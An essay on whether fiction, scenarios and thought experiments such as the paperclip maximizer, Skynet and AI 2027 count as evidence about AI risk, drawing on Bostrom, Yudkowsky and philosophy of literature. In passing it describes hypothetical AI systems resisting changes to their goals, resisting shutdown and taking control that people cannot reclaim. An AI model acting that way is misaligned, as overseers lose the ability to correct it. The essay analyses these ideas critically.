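# Fiction and Narrative Scenarios as Evidence in Reasoning about AI

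## Stories, scenarios and forecasts, and what makes something evidence

People have long used stories to reason about artificial intelligence (AI). Novels and films show machines that turn on their makers. Philosophers invent cases to test claims about how an intelligent machine would act, and researchers have recently written month-by-month accounts of how AI systems might come to run laboratories, governments and armies. People use all of these in arguments about whether AI is dangerous, but they disagree sharply about what such stories can establish.

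Stories influence reasoning about AI so much partly because the systems most in dispute do not yet exist. A doctor can learn what a drug does by observing patients who have taken it, but nobody can observe a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom also warned against using earlier inventions or the behaviour of human and animal minds as a guide. Without them, not much remains except imagination, and the broadcaster TRT World remarked in a survey of doom scenarios that the task often falls to philosophy and science fiction. This is less true than it was a few years ago, because incidents and laboratory tests in 2025 and 2026 have supplied some direct observations of AI systems misbehaving. Most of the stories,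 however, are about superintelligence, which nobody has observed.

### Fiction, scenario, thought experiment, forecast

*The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film, is fiction, which means the audience should imagine its content, not believe it. In the film, a computer network called Skynet gains intelligence, starts a nuclear war, and in 2029 sends a cyborg assassin back in time to kill the mother of the human resistance's leader.

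Whether a text is fiction does not depend on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives two examples: a physics textbook with mistakes in it is not fiction, and a historical novelist who by luck described exactly what happened would still have written a novel. The philosopher Kendall Walton looked at what a text is for. Readers treat a novel as a record of events in much the same spirit as children in a game treat tree stumps as bears. Janet Cooke made up much of "Jimmy's World", a 1980 *Washington Post* story, and most people regard it as a fraud and not as a short story because she presented it as news. James Cameron has no need to issue a correction about Skynet, because he presented *The Terminator* as fiction.

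A scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future, offered as something that could happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025) is a prominent example. One of its two endings also makes it a takeover scenario, in which AI systems end up with control that people cannot take back. It includes invented elements, such as a company called OpenBrain, but it is not fiction, because its writers want readers to judge whether events like these could really happen. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives other people something specific to dispute.

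Thought experiments also use imaginary cases, and usually have a beginning, a middle and an end. They differ from daydreams in that they aim at knowledge or understanding, according to *Thought Experiments* in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of the Possible. The best-known one about AI is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in the same 2003 paper. He gave two examples to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. One is a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt or free itself. The other has the single arbitrary goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later in the paper he imagines well-meaning programmers who give a system the paperclip goal by mistake. Without needing to hate anybody, the system turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip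 factories.

The machine's resistance follows from an argument Bostrom made about friendly machines. A system with goals judges each option by the goals it has now. If its top goal is X, it has a reason to refuse being changed to want Y when that would make X less likely. This protects a friendly goal just as well as a foolish one. But the argument holds only if, as Bostrom stated, the system has a definite structure of goals with a clearly identifiable one at the top. He doubted that human beings meet this condition, and it is far from obvious that AI systems will. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and *AI 2027* says their developers can write down the goals they want but cannot check whether training has instilled them.

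Someone could also object to the example's separation of intelligence from motive. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could be better at ethics than people are, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning. In his view, such a mind might well see that paperclips are a poor use of a planet and keep making them, because its motives come from how its designers built it and not from what it understands. Moral philosophers have long debated whether understanding and motive can be so completely separate, and the paperclip example assumes without argument that they can.

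Retellings have altered Bostrom's story. TRT World puts the machine in a paperclip factory, and a September 2026 column in The Irish Times has a stationery company instruct it to maximize output. Neither detail is in the 2003 paper. Both retellings also omit the obedient superintelligence that Bostrom described alongside the maximizer. Without it, the story looks like a prediction of what AI will do, but Bostrom's point was that the range of possible motives is wide.

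A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability or a date, which events can prove right or wrong. The same column reports one from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest at its approach. He said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he put the probability at about 10%. His forecast has a number and a deadline but no plot and hardly any mechanism. A document can contain both a scenario and a forecast. The events in *AI 2027* are a scenario, while its forecast is that 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI at or above the human level, with median estimates somewhat later. A reader may find the events far-fetched and the date reasonable, or the other way round.

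### What makes something evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose someone across the street from a shop wants to know whether it is open, and sees that the lights are on. If the lights are on 90% of the time when the shop is open and 30% of the time when it is closed, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. The new odds are the odds one gave the claim beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 1 should now think the odds are 3 to 1 that the shop is open, which is a probability of 75%. The sign above the door hangs there day and night, so its ratio is 100/100, or 1, which means that seeing it is no evidence, however large or vivid it is.

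The ratio can also compare two rival claims. LessWrong's *Likelihood ratio*, a reference page on a discussion site about reasoning, does this with a murder mystery. If there is a 25% chance that Professor Plum would have used poison and a 5% chance that Mrs. White would have, then finding the victim poisoned multiplies the odds of Plum's guilt relative to White's by five. But if Plum was probably abroad that night, those odds were very low to begin with, and multiplying them by five may still leave them low.

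The arithmetic also shows that a single forecast can settle little. If one person puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade at 10%, as Coxon did, and another puts it at 1%, their forecasts imply a 90% and a 99% chance of survival. Survival would therefore favour the second person by only 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Extinction would favour the first person by ten to one, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. Forecasters build a track record over many questions, but the most important questions here come up only once.

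Accounts of more than one event are also subject to the conjunction rule. Two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, so rain and a late train tomorrow cannot be more probable than a late train. Adding an event to a scenario can therefore lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called the rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, and found that people's intuitive judgments do not reliably obey it.

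### Four uses of a story in an argument

People can use a story as data about what happens. An accident report or a witness's honest account is data of this kind. A fictional film is not data about its subject, though its earnings are data about what audiences will pay to see. James Cameron got the idea for *The Terminator* from a fever dream about a metallic torso dragging itself out of an explosion, and he could have had that dream whatever the truth about intelligent machines. In his essay on generalizing from fictional evidence, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events as if someone had observed them.

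A story can instead be a source of hypotheses, suggesting something that a reader had not considered and can now check. The origin of the idea doesn't matter, because any support for it has to come from elsewhere. Lifland told AXRP that this was one of the purposes of the scenario he helped write, since other people could say which parts they thought would or would not happen, and build on it. Even writers who are critical of Hollywood tend to accept this use. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a think-tank report that defended concern about AI as a legitimate subject, Amnon Eden (2016) complained at length about blockbusters but granted that some science fiction had greatly contributed to the understanding of AI and its risks.

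A story can also test whether an abstract claim can be spelled out without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes a type of thought experiment that refutes a statement by showing that something the statement rules out as impossible is possible. The paperclip maximizer is an example. If someone holds that any sufficiently intelligent machine must come to share human motives, one coherent case of a machine that does not is enough to refute them. The case can be silly and improbable, so it is not evidence of how often such machines would turn up.

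Checks of this kind can go wrong. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite by imagining a spear thrown at its supposed edge. If the spear flies through, there was no edge, and if it bounces off something, that thing is itself in space. The conclusion does not follow, because space could be finite and still have no edge. A circle is like this, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the universe might be a three-dimensional version of one. Lucretius overlooked a possibility he could not picture. Writers of AI stories are more prone to the opposite mistake, in which something seems possible only because the story skips the step that would fail if anyone worked it out.

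Writers also use stories to persuade. Lifland acknowledged this, telling AXRP that readers find a scenario more pressing, more real and more compelling to read all the way through than an abstract argument. He may well be right, but if a skilful writer can make an unlikely future feel as real as a likely one, that feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is almost no evidence about which future to expect. Persuading people with a story isn't improper, though. A writer who has good grounds for a claim may choose a story as the best way to get people to attend to it, and critics should then examine those grounds.

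Most disputes over stories about AI depend on which of these uses someone has in mind. Eden complained that critics of AI risk often attack film plots as though researchers had proposed them as hypotheses, and that some critics even credited the plots to writers who had disowned them. He supported the second charge with two press articles, which show that the mix-up occurs but not how common it is. He held that serious writers on the subject worry about indifferent machines, not malevolent ones. TRT World has a milder case. It quotes the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn, who thought AI unlikely to give machines higher reasoning or a desire to kill all humans. Her doubt about desire is a fair answer to anyone who takes Skynet as a hypothesis, but only her doubt about higher reasoning bears on the paperclip maximizer, which never had such a desire.

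An Irish Times columnist has known the story of the paperclip maximizer for more than ten years and does not believe it, but he finds a poetic truth in it as a picture of companies that treat human lives as raw material for profit. He judges the story as a prediction and then uses it as persuasion for a cause of his own. Neither bears on whether a very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, which is all Bostrom needed the example to show. People on the other side of the argument also take more from the story than it supports when they cite it as a reason to expect a catastrophe. They have to find the probability elsewhere, because Bostrom's 2003 paper does not give one.

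## The argument that fiction is not evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he wrote that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first response mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objected to people starting from these stories at all, even though they did not believe the stories were true, and some of his reasons are better than others.

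### Yudkowsky's reasons

Storytellers aim to entertain rather than to predict accurately. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Bostrom, who calls this problem good-story bias: nobody makes films in which humanity dies out suddenly and without warning, although this may be more probable than a war that human heroes win. That seems right, but a writer who wants to entertain can still get a lot correct. Crime novelists' readers, for instance, would notice if the police in the book behaved like no police anywhere. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested a better explanation for why science fiction is unreliable. Novelists who write about the past or present have real examples to draw on, while science fiction draws mostly on other science fiction, so an AI film can be badly wrong and nobody in the audience can tell.

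Yudkowsky also argued that a story cannot express a probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each. He parodied the attempt with a hero who boards an alien ship and has a 30% probability of carrying a titanium sword, 20% a crowbar and 45% a black discus from Stonehenge, with a significant chance that somebody else went instead. Authors have to choose one weapon and one hero, even where an honest forecaster would say "I don't know".

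Readers looked for exceptions to the argument. One mentioned Mark Twain's "A Medieval Romance", which Twain breaks off by admitting that he cannot see how to get his hero out of trouble. Another had once tried to write a story using the rules of a role-playing game, so that chance would decide events. Yudkowsky answered that this would not help. If the stock market has a 60% chance of rising, a writer who rolls a die and reports a fall has still not told anyone about the 60%. A third reader noted that some programs for the board game Go judge a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. A large enough set of stories chosen that way would show how probable each outcome was, but nobody chooses novels at random from the possible futures, and the reader agreed that they make a poor sample. The argument therefore holds for any single story. Writers can still use stories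 and state probabilities alongside them, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did for the dates in *AI 2027*.

The most technical reason concerns the evidence needed to single out a possibility worth discussing, which Yudkowsky measured in bits. One bit is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, and in the simplest case it rules out half of the remaining alternatives. Suppose a courier has left a parcel at one of 1,024 houses. Ten clues that each halve the number of candidates will find it, because 2^10 = 1,024. After eight clues only four houses remain, and a neighbour's vague memory might be nearly enough to identify the right one. Someone who begins by asking "Was it number 617?" has skipped those eight clues and has no reason to ask about that house over any other.

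Yudkowsky called the idea that AIs will put people into capsules a 100-bit proposition, meaning that it is one of 2<sup>100</sup> alternatives, a number with 31 digits. It would take 98 bits of evidence to cut these down to four, and a few more to make one nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed before anyone has good reason to ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*.

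He did not derive the figure of 100 bits, and it depends heavily on what the proposition includes. The capsules, the simulated world and the human resistance all make the plot more specific, so it takes more evidence to single it out. The claim that AI systems will end up with control that people cannot take back has none of these details and needs far less evidence. People who mention *The Matrix* may mean only something this general. One reader defended the habit as a form of compression, because naming a film is much quicker than explaining the idea properly. The reader conceded, however, that listeners may infer a good deal that the speaker never meant, and that the essay had shown this to be a bigger problem than the reader had realized.

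A related worry is that starting from a film determines which questions people ask. *The Matrix* suggests armies of robots and a long war, so people ask who will win rather than how many kinds of mind an engineer could build, or how much the outcome depends on how the first ones are built. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or like *A.I.*, a question that leaves out every other possibility.

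In a later book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky tried to support this with experiments on anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answers were 25 and 45. Yudkowsky argued that if a meaningless number can do that, a whole book or television show should do much more. This is a guess, because the wheel gave a number to people who were estimating a number, and none of the anchoring experiments he described used a film. His point about questions doesn't depend on it. He also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism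 at the expense of emergency services that would help in any disaster.

Yudkowsky's last reason is that people cite events they know are fictional as if they had happened. Audiences of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date the films give for the start of Skynet's war. Yet when he asked people to suppose that somebody built a very intelligent AI, they would reply that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They sounded to him as if they were citing a real war on Alpha Centauri that might be repeated on Earth, rather than a prophecy. His evidence is his own conversations, so it does not show how common the habit is.

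In one of those conversations, Yudkowsky himself treated fiction as evidence. Somebody had argued that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge did not expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, citing Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized what he was saying. He wrote, "There is no *was* of Tunç Blumenthal." His reply would have been reasonable if the only question had been what Vinge believed, because a damaged character shows little about what Vinge expected of an undamaged one, but it had no bearing on what brain-computer interfaces would do.

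### How much an author's choice is worth

According to this argument, studios will make films about machines that rebel whether advanced AI is dangerous or harmless, because audiences enjoy them. If the chance of such films is 95% in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, and their existence is no evidence of danger. A larger number of films would not be evidence either, unless the danger itself led studios to make more.

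If AI is dangerous, that danger could have influenced some films about it. If researchers had good grounds for concern and screenwriters listened to them, a world with dangerous AI would produce slightly more films about dangerous AI, or different ones. But the influence would depend on what the screenwriters had heard and believed, so the film is at best an indirect report of somebody's opinion.

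Yudkowsky accepted that it is legitimate to say that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect his best forecast, and to give that choice an appropriate weight. An example with invented numbers shows how small that weight can be. Suppose a well-informed writer has a 70% chance of believing that the interfaces add little if this is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. A plain statement of that belief then has a likelihood ratio of 70/40, or 1.75.

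Now suppose the writer would create a feeble character 60% of the time when holding that belief and 50% of the time when not, because a plot often needs a weakened traveller whatever the writer believes. If the interfaces add little, the chance of a feeble character is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 57%. If they add a lot, it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 54%. The ratio is 57/54, about 1.06. The novel is evidence, but so weak that it adds almost nothing for anyone who can ask the author or read an essay in which the author states a view.

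A story would be stronger evidence if its author knew the subject well and the plot would have worked equally well with the opposite portrayal of AI. It is weaker evidence if the author borrowed that portrayal. If fifty screenwriters took their idea of AI from Skynet, their films add up to roughly one opinion, that of James Cameron, whose idea for *The Terminator* began as a nightmare.

### Hypotheses without support

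Some critics thought Yudkowsky rejected fiction altogether. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a blog post, reported a complaint that "hard-core" futurists, among whom it counted him, dismissed all science fiction as an irrational way to reason about the future. The discussion under his essay was more favorable to science fiction. One contributor thought that people who read none of it picture the future as the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, because they have never encountered the many other versions.

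The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to this argument in *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010). He agreed that fiction cannot provide much evidence, but he thought it could provide insight, often by suggesting a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would not need such insight because it would already have considered every hypothesis, but people consider very few. Dai listed several hypotheses he got from a single work of fiction published in 1992.

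One commenter on Dai's post had learned from the T-1000, the shape-changing assassin in *Terminator 2*, what a machine that simply pursues its goal might be like, but added that a real one would have killed its target at first sight and that Skynet could just have sent a 100-megaton bomb. Another commenter thought it a pity to depend on fiction for this, and wrote that it is better to ask directly what could happen than to ask which setting would make an entertaining story. The commenter described this as the difference between *The Terminator* and the paperclip maximizer.

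Dai's reply is more compatible with Yudkowsky's arithmetic than it may seem. Screenwriters do not choose plots blindly, and a thoughtful one may do a significant part of the 98 bits of work needed to narrow down 2<sup>100</sup> alternatives. But readers cannot tell from the story alone how much of that work the writer did, so they still have to check the idea some other way.

One reader gave a bolder reply in the discussion of *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), a post about lessons its writer drew from fiction before experiencing anything similar. The reader saw no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, provided that people do not mix up what it is about. As stated, this is hard to dispute, since *The Terminator* is evidence about its own story. But the dispute is over whether such a story is also evidence about the real world, which the reply does not address.

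Critics have since accused Yudkowsky himself of treating fiction as evidence. In one of his stories, two mechanical beings called Klurl and Trapaucius argue over whether "fleshlings" on a distant planet could become dangerous. Trapaucius is sure they could not, and Klurl keeps suggesting ways they might. The planet turns out to be much like Earth, and Klurl's suggestions come true. One reader called this a misuse of the story form. The ending looks like a test of the arguments, but Yudkowsky knew how human history had gone and could give Klurl the right guesses.

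A defender answered that Klurl makes no predictions and only objects to ruling things out. The defender also proposed a test for whether a story is fair. If a character prays and then wins the lottery, the story is unfair, because most people who pray do not win. If a character fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds, the story is fair, because classes usually help. The critic agreed that fairness depends on how probable the outcomes are in reality, but still thought this ending failed.

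The critic has the better case about the ending. Trapaucius could have been just as overconfident on a planet where the fleshlings never got beyond stone tools, so the story's outcome adds nothing to Klurl's logic. The defender's test is useful, but it only works if somebody already knows the usual outcome. People know roughly how often woodworking classes work, but nobody knows how often a species in the fleshlings' position, or a superintelligence, would become dangerous. Nobody can therefore use the test to distinguish a fair story about either from an unfair one.

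### Skynet as a charismatic threat

The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, applied the idea of charisma to threats. They took it from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as having superhuman powers. Conservationists know that the public cares more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, and Agar and Vilaça thought that Skynet is more charismatic than climate change in the same way. They also relied on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry, which would mean that worrying about Skynet leaves less worry for other things.

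They distinguished two kinds of causes for changes in how much people worry about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a climate report with worse findings than the last. An extrinsic cause, such as a film with attractive actors, provides no evidence. Their clearest example is *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus infects most of humanity. The series gave viewers no reason to fear the fungus, because no species of that genus is known to invade mammals. A scientific paper documenting infections in mice would give them one.

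Agar and Vilaça's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic causes restates the likelihood ratio, since an extrinsic cause would have occurred equally often whether or not the threat was real. Readers can also use it to sort the reasons for concern about AI one at a time. Agar and Vilaça counted ChatGPT's achievements as an intrinsic cause for worrying a bit more, and by their definition the incidents and laboratory tests of 2025 and 2026 count as well.

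Agar and Vilaça's conclusion that people risk worrying too much about superintelligence does not follow from the distinction. Judging whether people worry too much requires knowing how much worry the threat deserves, and they said they did not analyze that. A film can push worry in the right direction by accident. They accepted a referee's example, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), whose sudden ice age climate scientists do not take seriously but which drew attention to a real problem that Agar and Vilaça thought people were neglecting. *The Terminator* did the same for the risk from AI if people were neglecting it in 1984, but their framework provides no way to tell whether people were.

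Agar and Vilaça also argued that a language model trained on text from the internet would be unlikely to find America's nuclear launch codes there. This is a good objection to Skynet's plan, but a much weaker one to the general claim that an AI system might do great harm, which does not depend on launch codes.

### Dismissing a risk because it sounds like science fiction

The opposite mistake is to reject a claim about AI because it resembles a film. For example, someone might dismiss the possibility that an AI system would resist being switched off because that is the plot of *The Terminator*. But if studios would have made the film whether or not AI is dangerous, its existence is not evidence for or against the danger.

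A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had given talks on self-replicating machines that might destroy civilizations, an idea familiar from Fred Saberhagen's novels. The commenter noticed that some listeners did not take the idea seriously, although they might worry about more ordinary threats to humanity. One reference to science fiction seemed enough to make people regard the whole argument as science fiction. This is one person's impression of an audience, but it describes the mistake well. The commenter's remedy was to mention fiction only when it is directly relevant or a writer deserves credit for an idea, and only if doing so will not distort people's judgment too much.

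Disregarding a warning because its only source is fiction is sound reasoning, but it is easy to confuse with the mistake of treating that source as evidence that the warning is false. Suppose someone gives a claim about AI a 5% probability, and then a colleague warns that it is true. If the warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds go from 1 to 19 up to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. They then learn that the colleague's only source was a film. The warning no longer provides any evidence, so the probability should go back to 5%. It should not fall to 2%, because one person's bad reason for believing a claim is not a reason to think it false.

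A claim's resemblance to fiction may count slightly against it when nothing else is known. Exciting ideas spread more easily than dull ones with the same support, so a rumour that would make a good film deserves some extra suspicion. Once somebody gives the grounds for a claim, however, people can examine those instead. For example, Bostrom's argument that a machine will protect its goals depends on the machine having a definite structure of goals, and whether a given system has one does not depend on whether the argument resembles a film.

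People also say that such things only happen in films, meaning that they have never happened in reality. That is true of every kind of disaster until the first one happens. Yudkowsky compared this reasoning to that of people in flood research who refused heavily subsidized insurance and seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Human extinction is an extreme case because nobody could ever point to an earlier example.

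Reassuring predictions can also be stories. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who is not worried about war with nanotechnology because they expect a United Nations commission to develop the technology first, prevent it from spreading until a defence exists, and keep this up indefinitely. The prediction is correct only if every part holds, so the added detail should make it less convincing, but experiments suggest that such detail can make it more convincing. The same objection applies to stories in which engineers notice a dangerous AI in time and switch it off.

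Knowing about a fallacy does not stop people from accusing others of it selectively. Yudkowsky described experiments by Taber and Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students who knew more about politics were more prone to bias, because they could find more objections to arguments they disliked. He warned that teaching people about biases could harm them in the same way, by giving them new accusations to make against their opponents.

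## Whether readers can gain knowledge from fiction

Plato feared that poetry strengthened people's appetites at the expense of their reason. Many later writers have instead held literary cognitivism, the view that readers can gain knowledge about the real world from fiction and that this is part of fiction's value. A person can accept that readers learn from fiction but deny that this is part of its value. Harold, in *Literary Cognitivism*, compared learning from fiction, on this position, to using a hardback novel as a paperweight, which works but has nothing to do with why novels are worth having.

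### What readers might learn

Harold's main example is William Styron's *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967), a novel about the leader of an 1831 slave rebellion in Virginia. A reader might learn some facts about the rebellion, see how kindness can be cruel under slavery, and get an idea of what a slave's life was like, but all of this is open to doubt. Styron researched the period carefully but also invented a good deal, so readers need other sources to know which parts to believe. Critics of the novel worried that white readers would come away thinking they understood an experience they did not. Harold thought this illusion could be dangerous if people based policy decisions on it.

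One of the main sceptical works is *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) by the philosopher Gregory Currie. Peter Lamarque's review of the book lists the kinds of knowledge Currie considered. Currie accepted that readers can learn facts from a novel if they have reason to trust its author. Defenders of literary education usually care more about other kinds, such as knowing what it is like to be in prison, skill in reading other people's minds, a deeper understanding of human conduct, or the results of a thought experiment. For each kind, Currie asked what evidence there is that anybody has learned anything.

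He particularly doubted that fiction improves mind reading. Novelists often tell readers exactly what a character feels, but people don't get this information about those they meet. Practising on novels may therefore be like practising poker with everyone's cards face up, and could make people overconfident about their ability to understand others.

Currie also thought that nothing shows how the experience a reader imagines compares with the real one. In a 2020 review of *Imagining and Knowing*, Rafe McGregor suggested asking someone who has had the experience. A veteran of the fighting on Guadalcanal could read James Jones's *The Thin Red Line* and say whether it was like that. This works for war and prison, although other readers then depend on the veteran's word as well as on the novel. It doesn't work for a novel about life under a superintelligence, because nobody has had that experience.

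### Truths that a novel cannot support

Harold regarded an argument by Jerome Stolnitz (1992) as the principal objection to the idea that literature teaches truths a reader could state. Stolnitz thought that such truths tend to be either vague or unsupported by the work itself. If a novel makes a clear claim, such as the date of a rebellion, the evidence for it is in an archive. If it offers something deeper about love or cruelty, it is hard to say exactly what the claim is. Critics disagree, for instance, about whether Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* is a story of love and courage against ghosts or of a mind made ill by isolation and suppressed desire, so a reader has to choose an interpretation before drawing a lesson from it.

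Noël Carroll replied that a story can provide an argument without providing the evidence, because the evidence is already in the reader's memory. Someone watching a film about a jealous husband may think of couples they have known and notice for the first time what those couples had in common. Peter Kivy thought that readers treat a novel's themes as hypotheses, which they test against their own experience and what other people tell them. He counted this testing as part of reading, though it may continue for weeks after they finish the book.

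These replies work well for subjects that readers know about. But the evidence still comes from outside the novel, as Stolnitz said, and for some subjects readers have no relevant experience to remember. A film about a superintelligence can only remind its audience of people, existing machines, or other films.

Other defenders say that literature provides a different kind of knowledge, one that can't be written down as a list of truths. Martha Nussbaum thought that reading literature makes people imagine more precisely and feel events more keenly, so that they notice details they would otherwise miss. Harold worries that defining knowledge more broadly makes it more plausible that fiction provides it, but also makes the claim less significant. A propaganda film may also give people a new way of seeing their neighbours. Nussbaum may be right that careful readers notice more while reading a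 novel, but researchers would have to observe them to find out whether they also notice more afterwards.

### Whether critics care about truth

*Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994), by Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen, mainly challenges the claim about fiction's value. In his review of Currie, Lamarque restated their argument with an example. Suppose critics find the theme "hope springs eternal" in one novel and "hopelessness prevails" in another. They are interested in how well each novel develops its theme. They don't conclude that one of the novels must be mistaken, or consult psychologists about hope before deciding whether the books are any good.

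Currie called this view extremely implausible, because he thinks truth contributes to literary value. But he conceded that literary practice does not take truth seriously, and that critics who praise an author's psychological truthfulness hardly ever argue that the praise is deserved. Kivy objected that most people outside universities read novels for the story and not for its structure, and that if so, they have no special reason to ignore whether what they read is true.

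Lamarque and Olsen's account of critics as not checking whether a work's themes are true is convincing, but it does not show that readers learn nothing. Children learn the names of countries from collecting stamps, even if no dealer prices a stamp for its geography. But if critics do not check for truth, their praise of a classic is very weak evidence that its author was right about something.

### Currie's demand for evidence

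In *Book Symposium*, Currie accepted that fiction can give people reasonable beliefs, skills and sometimes knowledge, but complained that philosophers and literary theorists had made ambitious claims without looking for the empirical support those claims needed. He thought there was about as much evidence that fiction can dampen empathy as that it can increase it. Some studies have found that reading a single short story raises people's empathy, but Currie, replying to Schellekens in the same symposium, said that other researchers had found these results hard to replicate and that a project of his own had so far failed to support them.

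Schellekens suggested that looking for the effect of one book is a mistake. In her view, learning from fiction builds up over many books and mixes with the rest of a reader's life. Asking what someone learned from *Anna Karenina* may be like asking a friend what she learned in 1998, when the interesting question is what she learned in her formative years. Currie agreed that the effect might be slow but thought researchers could still study it. They probably cannot measure the harm from one cigarette, but they can measure the effect of smoking one to four a day and separate it from the effect of age.

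McGregor thought that Currie should have said what good evidence would look like. If researchers test people just after they finish a book, the effect may be too small to matter. If they wait for years, the effect may have grown, but the readers' lives will also have changed in other ways, making it hard to isolate the book's effect. This criticism is fair, but if the effect is this hard to detect, cognitivists have no grounds for being confident that it exists.

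Boyd objected in *Learning from Fiction?* that Currie holds fiction to a standard of reliability that science does not meet. Scientists aim at bold discoveries, which often overturn accepted ideas and may later be overturned themselves. Fiction has no peer review, but Boyd thought it faces other tests. Audiences judge it by their intuitions, critics judge it by their expertise, and rival storytellers respond with their own stories, as David Sloan Wilson did when he wrote *Atlas Hugged* in answer to Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

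Boyd is right that scientists are often wrong, but they discover their mistakes when observations fail to fit a theory, while audiences mostly judge whether a story is convincing. Aristotle even advised poets to prefer something impossible but believable to something possible but unconvincing. Wilson may show readers what Rand left out, but another novelist could take Rand's side, and the three novels would not settle who was right about the economy. Boyd also predicted that fiction has a bias towards cooperation, from which people have learned to be more sociable. This bias may have been good for them, but it would make fiction a less reliable source.

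### Imagining and believing

Lamarque suspected that Currie had decided the matter by conceptual analysis before he looked at any evidence. In the first part of his book, Currie separates imagining sharply from believing. Someone who believes that a neighbour is unhappy is wrong if she is happy, but someone who imagines that Anna Karenina is unhappy is right as long as Tolstoy represents her that way. Currie makes a similar distinction for emotions, and calls what audiences feel for Desdemona in *Othello* "quasi-pity". Some readers of Aristotle think that tragedy educates the emotions, and Lamarque asked who would need training in quasi-pity. Currie even suggested that readers may only be pretending to learn, just as they pretend the characters exist. Lamarque concluded that if the first part of the book is right, it already undermines the idea that people learn from fiction.

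This is only partly fair. Currie's distinction shows that readers cannot infer directly from what is true in a novel to what is true in the world, but not that such inferences always fail. Gilmore (2022), in *Commentary on Fiction*, pointed out that engineers test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel to learn about the stresses on a real one. This works because the model is similar to the aeroplane in the ways that matter. Currie's definitions do not establish whether quasi-pity is similar enough to pity, so he still needs his evidence.

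The idea of pretended learning seems to make things worse for cognitivists, because a person who falsely believes that a medicine works is worse off than one who knows that they don't know whether it does. But Gilmore also noticed that if readers only pretend to learn good lessons from fiction, perhaps they only pretend to learn bad ones too, and fiction does less harm than people fear. This is hard to reconcile with the psychological research that Harold summarized, which suggests that readers tend to believe what they read in stories unless something prompts them to scrutinize it.

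Allan Hazlett thinks that imagining something can itself be a way of knowing it. In a 2013 blog post, Hazlett used "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's term for an automatic, emotional representation of how things are, which may conflict with what a person believes. People who hesitate to drink clean water from a glass labelled "poison" alieve that the water is dangerous while believing that it is safe. Hazlett describes a traveller who follows a trustworthy host's directions through an unfamiliar city, feels threatened, and dismisses the feeling for good reasons. But the host has made a mistake, and the neighbourhood is dangerous. Hazlett thinks the traveller knew about the danger before believing in it, because the fear was a response to real signs.

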